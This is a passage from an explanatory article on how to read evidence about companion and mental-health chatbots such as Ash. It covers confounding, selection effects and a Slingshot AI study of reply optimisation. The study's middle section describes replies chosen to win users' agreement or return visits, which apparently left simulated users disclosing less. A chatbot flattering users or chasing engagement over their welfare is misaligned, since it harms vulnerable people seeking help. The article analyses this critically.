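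The causation could also run the other way. The researchers measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so someone who lost touch with her friends during the year might have become unhappy and then turned to the chatbot. Use at the start, which came before the outcome, had no significant direct link with later well-being. Almost two-thirds of the original participants didn't answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently. The study is weak evidence that companions make people worse off, but it suggests that a year of continued use is poor evidence of benefit.

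Data from Ash, a mental health chatbot, appear to show the opposite. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, cite a study in which people who used Ash more improved more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and has a commercial interest in people coming back to it.

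Ash may well help people, as Therabot did in a randomised trial, but use and improvement could be linked even if Ash did nothing. Suppose 50 of 100 users would recover anyway, and recovery encourages people to continue, so 80% of those who recover stay and 40% of the others do. Then 67% of those who stay will have recovered, compared with 25% of those who leave.

Zhu and colleagues give their own reason not to equate return visits with recovery. They trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behaviour, such as gaining an insight, agreeing with the chatbot or coming back within days, and used its predictions to choose replies in simulated conversations. When they chose replies only to make the user agree, predicted return visits rose 95% as much as when they used a balanced mixture of 26 signals. Replies chosen for users' agreement and appreciation also reduced signs of distress, but the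 simulated users wrote shorter messages. The researchers concluded that these users were disclosing less and that their welfare had not improved.

When the researchers instead chose replies for signs of therapeutic progress, the simulated users gained more insight but expressed more negative emotion, and predicted return visits hardly changed. Facing a problem can be unpleasant, so a company that optimised only for return visits might train its chatbot to avoid the conversations that help most.

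Slingshot AI then trained a new version of its chatbot, Ash, on the balanced mixture and randomly assigned real users to the new or the old version. More people came back to the new one, and they showed more signs of therapeutic progress. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the new version just attracted people who were already recovering. But the researchers didn't measure depression, because few people complete repeated questionnaires and those who drop out may differ from those who stay. The company could learn more by giving the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, to a random sample of both groups and making a special effort to reach people who had stopped using Ash.
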